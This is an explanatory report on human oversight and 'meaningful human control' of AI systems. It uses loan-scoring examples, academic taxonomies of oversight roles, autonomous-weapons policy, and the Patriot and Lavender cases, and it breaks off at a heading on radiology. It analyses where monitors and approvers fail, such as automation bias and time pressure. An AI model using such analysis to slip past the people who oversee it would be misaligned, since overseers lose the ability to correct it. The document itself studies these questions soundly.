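# Meaningful human control over AI systems: real-time evaluators, delayed observers and external auditors

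## The roles a person can have in overseeing an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberate monitoring of that system by people who have the power to intervene, in order to reduce its risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The related phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, is stricter. It requires that the system respond to human reasons and that some person be able to understand its behaviour and answer for it. Neither phrase specifies what the person does, and the jobs differ more than the shared word "oversight" suggests. Some people approve each output of a system, while others watch it run, set its limits, read its logs or audit it from outside.

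Suppose two banks each use a model to score consumer loan applications. When an application scores below the cut-off, the bank's software drafts a refusal. At the first bank, a loan officer has to sign the refusal before the software sends it. She is an approver because the output cannot take effect without her action. An output takes effect when it changes something in the world, here when the bank tells the applicant that the loan is refused. At the second bank, the software sends the refusal at six in the evening unless a supervisor, who watches the day's refusals on a screen, holds it back. He is a real-time monitor because the system acts by default and he can stop it in time. Both are real-time evaluators, people who can judge and change a particular refusal while it is still a draft.

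Other people who oversee the software have no such power over the refusal. The policy-setter is a risk manager who never sees the application. She decided last spring that the software may refuse loans on its own only below 10,000 euros, and she can change that limit next spring. The delayed observer is a reviewer in the complaints department who reads a sample of last month's refusals. He can have the bank write again with an apology and an offer, or press for a different cut-off, but the applicant has already been told of the refusal. The external auditor is a firm independent of both the bank and the model's developer. It may test a year of decisions against a standard, such as a ban on discrimination by sex, but what it can change depends on who reads its report.

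"Real-time evaluator" and "delayed observer" are plain descriptions, not technical terms. Most of the literature calls the approver the "human in the loop" and the real-time monitor the "human on the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also lists the "human out of the loop", for systems that run without direct intervention, and the "human in command", who determines how a system works at a high level and so resembles the policy-setter. Human-factors engineers used more literal names. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) separates "approval", "override" and "inform", the last for a supervisor who learns what the machine has done but cannot change it. Miller thought "report" might be a better word than "inform", because there may be little reason to tell a supervisor who cannot override the machine anything before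 the job is finished.

### A test for who is in the loop

People use the "loop" terms loosely. Computer scientists say "human in the loop" both of an annotator who labels training examples when a learning system queries them and of a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to sort the cases causally, by whether the process could still produce an effective decision without the person. If it could not, the person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. If the process produces its decision by default but the person could step in to prevent, modify or override it, he is on the loop, and they compare him to a switch. For example, a loan refusal that needs an officer's approval is never sent if she is absent, whereas one that a supervisor can only intervene to stop is sent without him.

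The word "effective" matters in that definition because the first bank's software writes a refusal without the officer, but the refusal has no effect until she signs it. An officer whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore still in the loop, even if she signs four hundred refusals a day without opening a file.

A monitor who checks one of the bank's refusal letters, finds it sound and leaves it alone makes no difference to that letter, which would have gone out anyway. Baum and Laux accept this, but add that the monitoring still serves a purpose because the monitor would have stopped a defective letter. A monitor who does step in is as necessary to the result as any approver. The two roles differ only when the person does nothing, since a letter goes out unless a monitor stops it but is held until an approver clears it.

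Baum and Laux then divide the people on the loop by when they influence the system. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system run and can change the decision at hand. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews daily logs or similar records and changes how the system behaves from then on. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets constraints or authorisations before the system acts. Only the synchronous mode lets a person change an individual decision, while the other two modes affect the process that produces decisions.

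It would be easy to read "synchronous" as "fast", and that would be a mistake. Suppose the bank keeps each day's refusals overnight, and a reviewer goes through the batch next morning before anything leaves. Her latency, the time between an event and the moment a person can act on it, is most of a day. She is a real-time evaluator all the same, because she can still change each letter before it takes effect; Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". A supervisor who gets an alert two seconds after a letter has gone is a delayed observer. (By their own test the batch example is a little off. If nothing leaves until the reviewer has finished, her review is a gate and she is in the loop, not on it. The point about elapsed time survives either way.)

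A person who is present can have a different role for each decision a system makes, so the question "is there a human in the loop?" can be answered only for a specific decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too quickly for the driver to correct it. The driver is not a real-time monitor of the braking, although he is sitting in the car, but he is a policy-setter for it if he can adjust its sensitivity. The same driver may be an approver of lane changes, if he has to confirm each one, and a monitor of the route, if he can override the car's choice.

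The bank has the same problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Baum and Laux treat that as a legal question that their causal analysis does not settle. If the score is the decision, the loan officer who signs the letter does so after the decision has been made, and the relevant person is whoever could have changed the score.

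Every design choice constrains what a system later does, so a policy-setter must also be distinguished from an ordinary engineer. Baum and Laux require that a policy-setter act on a live process, have a particular context of use in mind, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. They treat the last requirement as the most important, since a limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design.

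Baum and Laux's other dimension concerns how the person thinks, specifically whether she could have reached the same judgement by independent means. They call the arrangement complementary if she could, as when a judge weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case, and hybrid if she could not, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. A person on the loop can drift from a complementary arrangement into a hybrid one. Their example is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped over the years by the warning system's predictions. He can still override the system, but he does so with ideas he got from it, which makes him a weaker check than someone with independent judgement.

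Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for a person on the loop who has systematic preparation and is in a real position to monitor, intervene and substantially reduce risk. An approver is part of the process, so approving alone does not make someone an overseer. One person can hold both roles, and in a small bank she may have to, but then she is checking a process that she also runs. To reduce this conflict, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation or using software that shows her where her judgement differs from an outside benchmark.

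### The older scale of automation

Engineers used to place these arrangements on a single scale from full human control to full automation. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels in 1978, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied the idea separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it acts automatically unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because the human changes from a gate that actions must pass through to a switch that can stop them. The examples of the sleeping approver and the sleeping monitor support this view, since the system waits for approval in the first case but acts in the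 second. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) includes the same step in a five-level scale for weapons, with approval at level 3 and a limited time to veto at level 4.

The change from level 6 to level 7 is arguably bigger than the change from level 5 to level 6. At level 6, outputs no longer wait for the person's approval, but the person can still stop each one. At level 7, in Miller's account, the automation acts on its own authority and only has to report, so the person changes from a real-time monitor to a delayed observer.

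Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing automation and human control on a single line, because this implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, whereas a good design can have a great deal of both. He also quotes Sheridan's later remark that readers had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". For this report, the scale's worst gap is that it has no place for the policy-setter. A bank whose software refuses small loans without telling anyone is at the most automated end, however carefully the risk manager chose the 10,000-euro limit. Miller instead measured several things separately, including the resources a subordinate may commit. An assistant who may make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit has more autonomy than one who needs approval for anything over $100, even if both otherwise work unsupervised.

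The scale and the gate-and-switch test both cover little of what the person may do apart from letting an output through. Chiodo and colleagues use tools from computability theory to classify oversight on this basis. In "trivial monitoring" the human can only let the machine proceed or halt it. In "endpoint action" the machine leaves the last step to the human. In "involved interaction" the two pass the work back and forth. A route planner that offers the driver one route to accept or reject falls under trivial monitoring, but if it offers several routes it falls under endpoint action. A loan officer who can only sign or decline to sign and the supervisor with a hold button are therefore both doing trivial monitoring, although Baum and Laux's division separates them. Both divisions are useful. The one by Chiodo and colleagues matters here because someone who can only halt a wrong refusal still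 cannot grant the loan.

### Control, oversight and layers

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, drawing on how writers on management describe company boards. Those writers describe control as the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, control is what engineers and operators do before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

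So far, the supervisor with the hold button exercises control, and the complaints reviewer exercises oversight. Manheim and Homewood's category of "active oversight" complicates this division because it includes people who monitor a running system and can step in, as well as audits and adversarial tests before release. The real-time monitor therefore counts as exercising both control and oversight. Manheim and Homewood partly acknowledge this overlap. They write that preventive oversight ultimately needs a control to work through, and they give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector, which can be described either as an automated line plus an overseer or as a single system with a human in the loop. They think management should decide which description to use and record the decision. An outsider therefore can't tell from the terms "control" and "oversight" alone whether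 a person can stop an output.

Their scheme better explains the purpose of late review. Banks sometimes find a fraud in time to reverse the transaction, and when harm is that easy to repair, late review may be enough. When the harm can't be repaired, review can still keep a failure from recurring, warn other firms, and make managers more careful in advance. All of this depends on someone noticing the failure, and firms have reasons not to look hard for failures.

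*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts overseers by what they work on. In the real-time layer, a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, someone watches the system over many cases and recalibrates or retrains it, such as a designer who looks for drift in a model's performance. In the compliance layer, someone enforces regulations and contracts. People in one layer can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer. The paper defines compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", but its example is a delayed observer, a hospital compliance officer who orders that a model be retrained in response to patient reports.

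None of these works uses the five roles from the bank, so the placements below are the nearest fit.

| Role | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | In the loop | Control | User of the system, real-time overseer, or both |
| Real-time monitor | On the loop, synchronous | Control, and also "active oversight" | Real-time layer |
| Policy-setter | On the loop, anticipatory | Control if the limit is operational, oversight if it is a governance rule | Mostly the systemic layer |
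| Delayed observer | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight | Systemic or compliance layer |
| External auditor | Outside the taxonomy | Oversight | Compliance layer, or the regulation around it |

The sharpest disagreement is about what "oversight" means. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be able to intervene, and their standard case is someone who can stop an output in time. Manheim and Homewood's standard case is what people can still do once an output can no longer be stopped. A company that promises "human oversight" of its loan model could therefore mean that someone can veto any refusal or that someone checks the logs every quarter, and it could cite a credible paper for either meaning.

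Baum and Laux also leave the auditor's role unclear. They consider only systems in operation and exclude "post-hoc auditing", yet they give weekly audits as an example of the asynchronous mode. They presumably mean to distinguish a reviewer who can adjust the system from an auditor who can only report on it, though they do not say so in those words. Manheim and Homewood clearly place the auditor among the external and regulatory forms of oversight.

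### What a person needs in order to oversee well

Knowing a person's role in oversight is not enough to tell whether she is effective in it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. She needs causal power over the system or at least over its effects. A mere observer has none, and neither does a person with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where nobody acts on her objections. She needs self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and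 carry it through. Exhaustion takes this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it. She also needs fitting intentions. Someone who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour lacks these, even though she has the power and knowledge the job requires.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers a little experimental support for this link, at least as people feel it. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash. An organisation may still blame an overseer who had no meaningful choice. Chiodo and colleagues adopt the term "moral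 crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame and so helps a faulty system stay in use.

Stated this generally, the conditions can sound close to a truism: a person can avert a risk if she knows about it, is able to avert it and wants to. Sterz and colleagues say that how much of each is enough varies with the context, and they leave the question open. Chiodo and colleagues complain that such accounts stay abstract and do not distinguish between set-ups. Several of the works cited here agree with each other, but Baum is an author of three of them, so their agreement is limited support. The conditions are more useful alongside a list of what can undermine them. Time pressure can deprive an overseer of knowledge and, in extreme cases, of power, if she has only a split second to override the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to treat the absence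 of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence. It grows with the machine's reliability, because paying attention to a system that is nearly always right seems a waste. Accountability can also backfire, since an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides an output may decide to let a doubtful one pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that interface designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but can make the work satisfying enough that good intentions are more likely to last.

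In any particular case, the conditions are that the person can see the error, recognise it as an error, and act on it before it takes effect.

Gaube and colleagues ask much the same questions about anyone who monitors or intervenes: whether the information is available, whether the person notices it and reads it correctly, whether she has the authority and skill to act, and whether an intervention is feasible. They treat latency as part of the information problem. It is a separate question here because it distinguishes a real-time evaluator from a delayed observer. Measuring recognition requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags. A loan officer who sends back every refusal has a perfect hit rate, but she also flags every correct refusal, so the hit rate alone doesn't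 show whether she can tell correct refusals from wrong ones.

Suppose the bank's software has read an applicant's monthly income as her annual income. If the loan officer's screen shows the payslip, she can see the mistake, probably recognise it within a minute, and withhold her signature. If the screen shows only the score, she can't see the mistake, so her power to stop the letter doesn't help the applicant. The supervisor with the hold button might also catch it when work is slow. The risk manager won't, since she sees no applications, and the complaints reviewer will if the applicant complains.

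Now suppose the model refuses women slightly more often than men with the same finances. Each refusal looks defensible on its own, so the officer cannot detect the pattern even by reading every file carefully. It appears only across thousands of decisions, where the complaints reviewer or the auditor may find it if someone gives them the records. They can then press for a change before the next batch of applications, but the answer to the fourth question is still no for the women the bank has already turned down.

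## Autonomous weapons and the origin of "meaningful human control"

In the debate about weapons, "autonomous" usually describes a system that selects and attacks targets without further human action after launch. Unlike a wrongly refused loan, a missile strike cannot be reversed, so a delayed observer can only affect later strikes. The debate has therefore been about what a person must know and do before the weapon fires.

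### Why "human control" was not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be legal if the system had properly assessed the principles of the laws of war.

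The promise and the note are consistent if "human control" means only that somebody planned the mission. But as Article 36 pointed out, a human would set at least some parameters for any weapon that anyone envisages, so this definition wouldn't rule out any of them.

Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, why a particular object has been selected as a target, and the weapon's effects there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

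A requirement of positive action alone would be easy to meet. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. By Baum and Laux's test she is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without her, but a wire from the light to the trigger could replace her. Whatever turns on the light chooses the target, and if it mistakes a school bus's warm engine for an armoured vehicle's, she will fire on the bus. Article 36 (2015) later told British members of Parliament that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

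It is harder to say what counts as one attack. The briefing for diplomats discusses sensor-fuzed shells, which armies already have. A commander picks an area and fires. The shell's sensors search it for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. The commander does not choose the vehicle, but if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, she can be expected to know what else is there and to weigh the risk to civilians.

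She is closer to a policy-setter than to an approver of targets, and Article 36 allows for this role by accepting that one attack may include several target objects. This matters because a shell that searches a field for a few seconds and a drone that searches a province for a week both begin with one positive human action. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings. It also warned that claims of better sensors would lead armies to use such systems over wider areas and for longer, but it did not say how wide or how long would be too much.

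### A definition to fit existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, agreed that the person with the button has no meaningful control, but thought that some campaigners were asking for a level of control that had rarely existed in war. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Armies have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and a rock can't be stopped once it is thrown. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because he combines what the sensors show with what he knows about the weapon, the possible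 targets and the situation, and judges whether to fire.

Their own definition has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Finally, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

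This list leaves out Article 36's positive action for each attack because there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. At least 30 countries have defensive systems for such situations, which shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and watching it so that they can switch it off. In this report's terms, a policy-setter and a real-time monitor have replaced the approver.

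Horowitz and Scharre insist that no definition of meaningful human control is practical if it rules out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy. It is hard to dispute that governments would refuse to sign such a definition, but the requirement is close to circular as a guide to what control is, because it fits the definition to the same weapons that the definition would be used to assess.

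They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way of making sure that people obey the existing ones. If it only serves to ensure obedience, a weapon would need only to comply reliably with the laws of war. Article 36 bases its case for a separate requirement on the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines when the harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argued that the law requires people to make a moral judgement, and that handing this judgement to software would change the nature of the law even if the software's answers looked acceptable.

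Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem the extra requirement would solve and find some possible answers in the literature. There might be nobody to hold accountable when a weapon malfunctions. People might stop being morally responsible for killing. And unlike a faulty shell, which misses once, a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

### The American formula: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

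Instead of "meaningful human control", the United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgement. A commander can do so long before a weapon finds its target, and "appropriate" allows the amount to vary from one weapon to another. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as a commentary in War on the Rocks stresses. The commentary prefers "judgment" to "loop", arguing that "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. It also gives a military reason, which is that American forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, and a monitor who has lost the link to a weapon cannot stop it.

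The American formula requires less of the person at the moment of attack than Article 36's does, but the directive requires more of the people who build and test the weapon. It calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software, realistic testing, and established training and tactics. Horowitz and Scharre list further requirements from the earlier version, including time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Article 36's three requirements have no counterpart to these.

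The directive dates from November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as its most recent update. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 12 June that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had ordered another update within 90 days, by early September (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if it shortened testing or reduced operators' room for judgement. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Those definitions sort weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting targets, so changing them could change which weapons count as autonomous.

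Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the formula into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill, which the committee finished on 10 June, that would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Once the requirement was in a statute, only Congress could change it, whereas an administration can rewrite its own directive.

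American targeting doctrine shows how much the formula permits. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. A chapter on the future envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would change the human's role from approver to real-time monitor. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", which would have no human monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter because the official was describing present practice rather than possible future systems.

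### Tracking and tracing

Horowitz and Scharre's contrast between the pilot and the person with the button is convincing, but it leaves open what control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will, where philosophers ask what sort of control over an action makes a person responsible for it, given that actions, like everything else, have causes.

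They start from the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the necessary sort of control "guidance control". First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, fails this condition because what keeps him indoors does not respond to that reason, even though it is part of his own mind. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. A brainwashed person fails this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she knowingly chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards.

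Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count machines as part of the process. When a commander acts through a drone, the drone's software helps produce the decision, along with her own thinking and her staff's. They ask whether this whole process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone.

The first question gives them the **tracking condition**, which they spell out with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief is knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a system that checks whether there are children at a target, the test has two parts:

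- if there were children at the target, the system would register that there are;
- if there were no children at the target, the system would not register any.

Both parts concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a record of correct answers cannot prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then noticed that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

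To meet the condition, a system must track the facts and respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. A drone that correctly detects children and strikes anyway fails because it does not respond to the reason their presence gives for holding fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection and accept that designers will have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

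The second question leads to the **tracing condition**. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to when he was sober and decided to drink and drive. With a complex machine, responsibility may also trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to be able to understand what it can do and its possible effects. That same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

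The tracing condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well and all the necessary knowledge exists.

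On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it. Suppose an officer sets a ship's gun to fire for one night at anything that approaches above a certain speed, in a stretch of sea that she has good reason to believe is closed to aircraft. She chose the place and the hours because she knows which objects the gun cannot tell apart, and she expects to answer for the result. The gun would remain under meaningful human control while she slept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

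A system can also fail with a human approving every strike. Suppose an officer sees only a name, a location and a score, and approves a strike on anyone who scores above 80. The score depends largely on whom the person calls. A journalist who calls many fighters will also score above 80, and the officer will approve a strike on him. Neither the model nor the officer responds to the difference between the journalist and a fighter. If the engineers assume that the officer checks each case, while the officer assumes that the engineers have accounted for journalists, tracing fails as well.

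Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not mean any of this as a licence to deploy such weapons now. They hold that current robots cannot apply the laws of war in an unstructured environment, so letting them start attacks there without supervision would put them outside meaningful human control. They also doubt that commanders can yet meet the tracing condition. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would have to consider before deployment, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

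### Whose reasons, and how anyone could check

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to the traffic rules over a driver's own interpretation of them. They also describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under her meaningful control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. In their view, control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

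These two verdicts are hard to reconcile because they depend on different kinds of reasons. In the car, the reasons that matter are the ones the driver ought to follow, while in the unlawful attack they are the ones the commander actually has. Philosophers call the first kind normative reasons and the second kind motivating reasons. A pilot who believes a bus is carrying soldiers when it is full of children has a motivating reason to fire but a normative reason not to.

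The theory behind the tracking condition seems to need normative reasons. An addict who takes a drug acts effectively on a motivating reason, her craving, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. If the tracking condition works the same way, the weapon in the unlawful attack fails it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to withdraw their verdict.

Normative reasons raise a separate problem. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that a strike would kill children counts equally against it for the designer, the commander and everyone else, so we cannot tell who controls a weapon from the fact that it responds to that reason. One could reply that utilitarianism is false, or return to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theory of responsibility. A reply that gives up less is to use tracking to judge whether the system responds as it should,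 and tracing alone to determine who answers for it.

The more common complaint is that the term is vague. The United Nations disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted in 2014 that people had begun to drop Article 36's words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon system, certain critical functions or each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* observes that governments agree only that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

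Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, replies with a test of three factors: time, geography and discernment. The first two are the limits that Article 36 found in sensor-fuzed shells, and they have the advantage that a lawyer can measure them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. Their account does not settle such disputes, although it does separate an argument about the values a system should serve from an argument about whether it serves them. (The American formula is no more precise. "Appropriate" can mean almost anything until someone says appropriate for what.)

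Testing is a harder problem, in my judgement harder than vagueness.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, but this condition covers situations that have not happened, and testers can only try the ones they think of. For example, the people who tested the wolf classifier on ordinary photographs had no reason to doubt it. Restricting where a weapon operates helps by reducing the number of situations to test. An armed force could also test the people who approve targets by inserting targets it knows are false and measuring the share they reject, which is their hit rate. Mixing in valid targets would give their false-alarm rate, the share of valid targets they reject.

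### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence missile system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing everyone on board. Horowitz and Scharre cite the shootdowns in a footnote as a real example of a failure for which perhaps nobody is accountable. Yet they also give supervised air defences as an example of weapons over which people have meaningful control.

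The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The computer's criteria were also generic, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world when the battery needed to recognise only those that Iraq might use.

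The crew therefore took the positive action that Article 36 calls for, but without adequate information. They did more than press a button when a light came on, but most of what they knew about the target came from the classification they were supposed to judge. On Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the failure lies in the information and the training. On the tracking condition, it lies in the criteria, which a friendly aircraft on the wrong flight path could satisfy, much as a husky in the snow could pass for a wolf. Whoever chose those criteria had more influence over the outcome than the crew did in the minute they had, and could have narrowed the criteria before the war, without time pressure.

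The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such reliance on automation makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the sky over Iraq held far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. Involvement alone would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew were already involved. They needed a way to identify the aircraft that did not depend on the system's own classification.

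### The reported 20-second approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and the army used its output to choose whom to bomb. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the target was a man, although the officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

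The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

In both accounts, a human approves the target before the strike, but the accounts differ over what that person does. If the officers are right, the check would have caught a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. More time would not have changed that unless the officer used it to look at something else. Twenty seconds is not necessarily too short, since Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot may have less. The check's value depends more on what the officer could learn in that time beyond Lavender's output. If the military is right, analysts had independent evidence and could have rejected a bad recommendation. Records of how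 many recommendations they rejected, and why, would do much to show which account is right.

If senior commanders knew the error rate, accepted it and expected to answer for the consequences, then they understood the system and their own responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reading of the unlawful attack, the system could then count as being under those commanders' meaningful control, however little the approving officers contributed. That would make it easier to hold the commanders responsible, but it would not have protected anyone whom the system had wrongly marked.

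### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Meaningful human control was a major theme of the first meeting, but the members have never agreed to adopt it as a rule. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas, all based on the same body of law. In March 2026 the United States was still objecting to the term "human control" at the talks. The governmental experts adopted their report on 4 September.

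At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, the members agreed that a group of governmental experts would spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, Anews reported. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The experts will make recommendations on its legal nature, and a binding protocol is one possibility. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

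The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Those prohibitions depend on what a weapon does and what it targets, so states could agree to them without first settling what makes human control meaningful. To restrict the remaining weapons, states would still have to specify what a person must know and do before one fires.

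## Radiologists who read scans with AI

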